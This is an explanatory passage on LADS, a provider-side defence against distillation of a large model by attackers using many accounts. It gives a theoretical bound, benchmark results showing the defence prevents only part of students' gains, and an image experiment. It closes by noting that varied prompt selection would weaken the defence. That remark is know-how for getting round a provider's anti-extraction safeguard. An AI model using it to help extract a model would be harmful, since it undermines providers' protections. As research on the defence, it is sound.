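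When $K$ accounts each send $T$ prompts, the gap between a student's performance on the collected data and on new data normally shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{KT}$. Diao and colleagues prove a bound for LADS whose main term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{NT}$, where $N$ is the number of groups the prompts fall into. If an attacker uses 100 accounts and all the prompts fall into four groups, this term is five times larger than it would be with independent responses. The bound's other terms depend on how similar the prompts in each group are.

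LADS was tested on student models that learned mathematics and programming from a much larger model. The table shows the students' scores and how much of their improvement LADS prevented.

| Test | Student | Before training | Ordinary sampling | LADS | Improvement prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.59% | 73.39% | 62.72% | 36% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.70% | 73.16% | 60.13% | 26% |
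| MATH (competition mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.54% | 28.18% | 22.47% | 39% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.20% | 32.66% | 27.57% | 19% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.70% | 71.95% | 65.20% | 44% |

So the students still made most of the progress they would have made otherwise. The set-up also favoured LADS, because the training data contained ten wordings of every prompt, which guaranteed many near-duplicates. In a separate image experiment, the effect depended heavily on how closely the random numbers matched. When they matched fully and the provider grouped every request correctly, the distance between the student's images and real ones rose from 8.50 to 29.8 on a standard measure. It rose only to 9.20 when 70% of the noise was shared and 70% of requests were grouped correctly.

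Diao and colleagues did not test an attacker who selects prompts. Their analysis suggests that LADS would be more effective against an attacker who keeps choosing prompts on the student's weakest subject, because more prompts would fall into the same few groups. Selecting for variety would spread the prompts over more groups and make LADS less effective.
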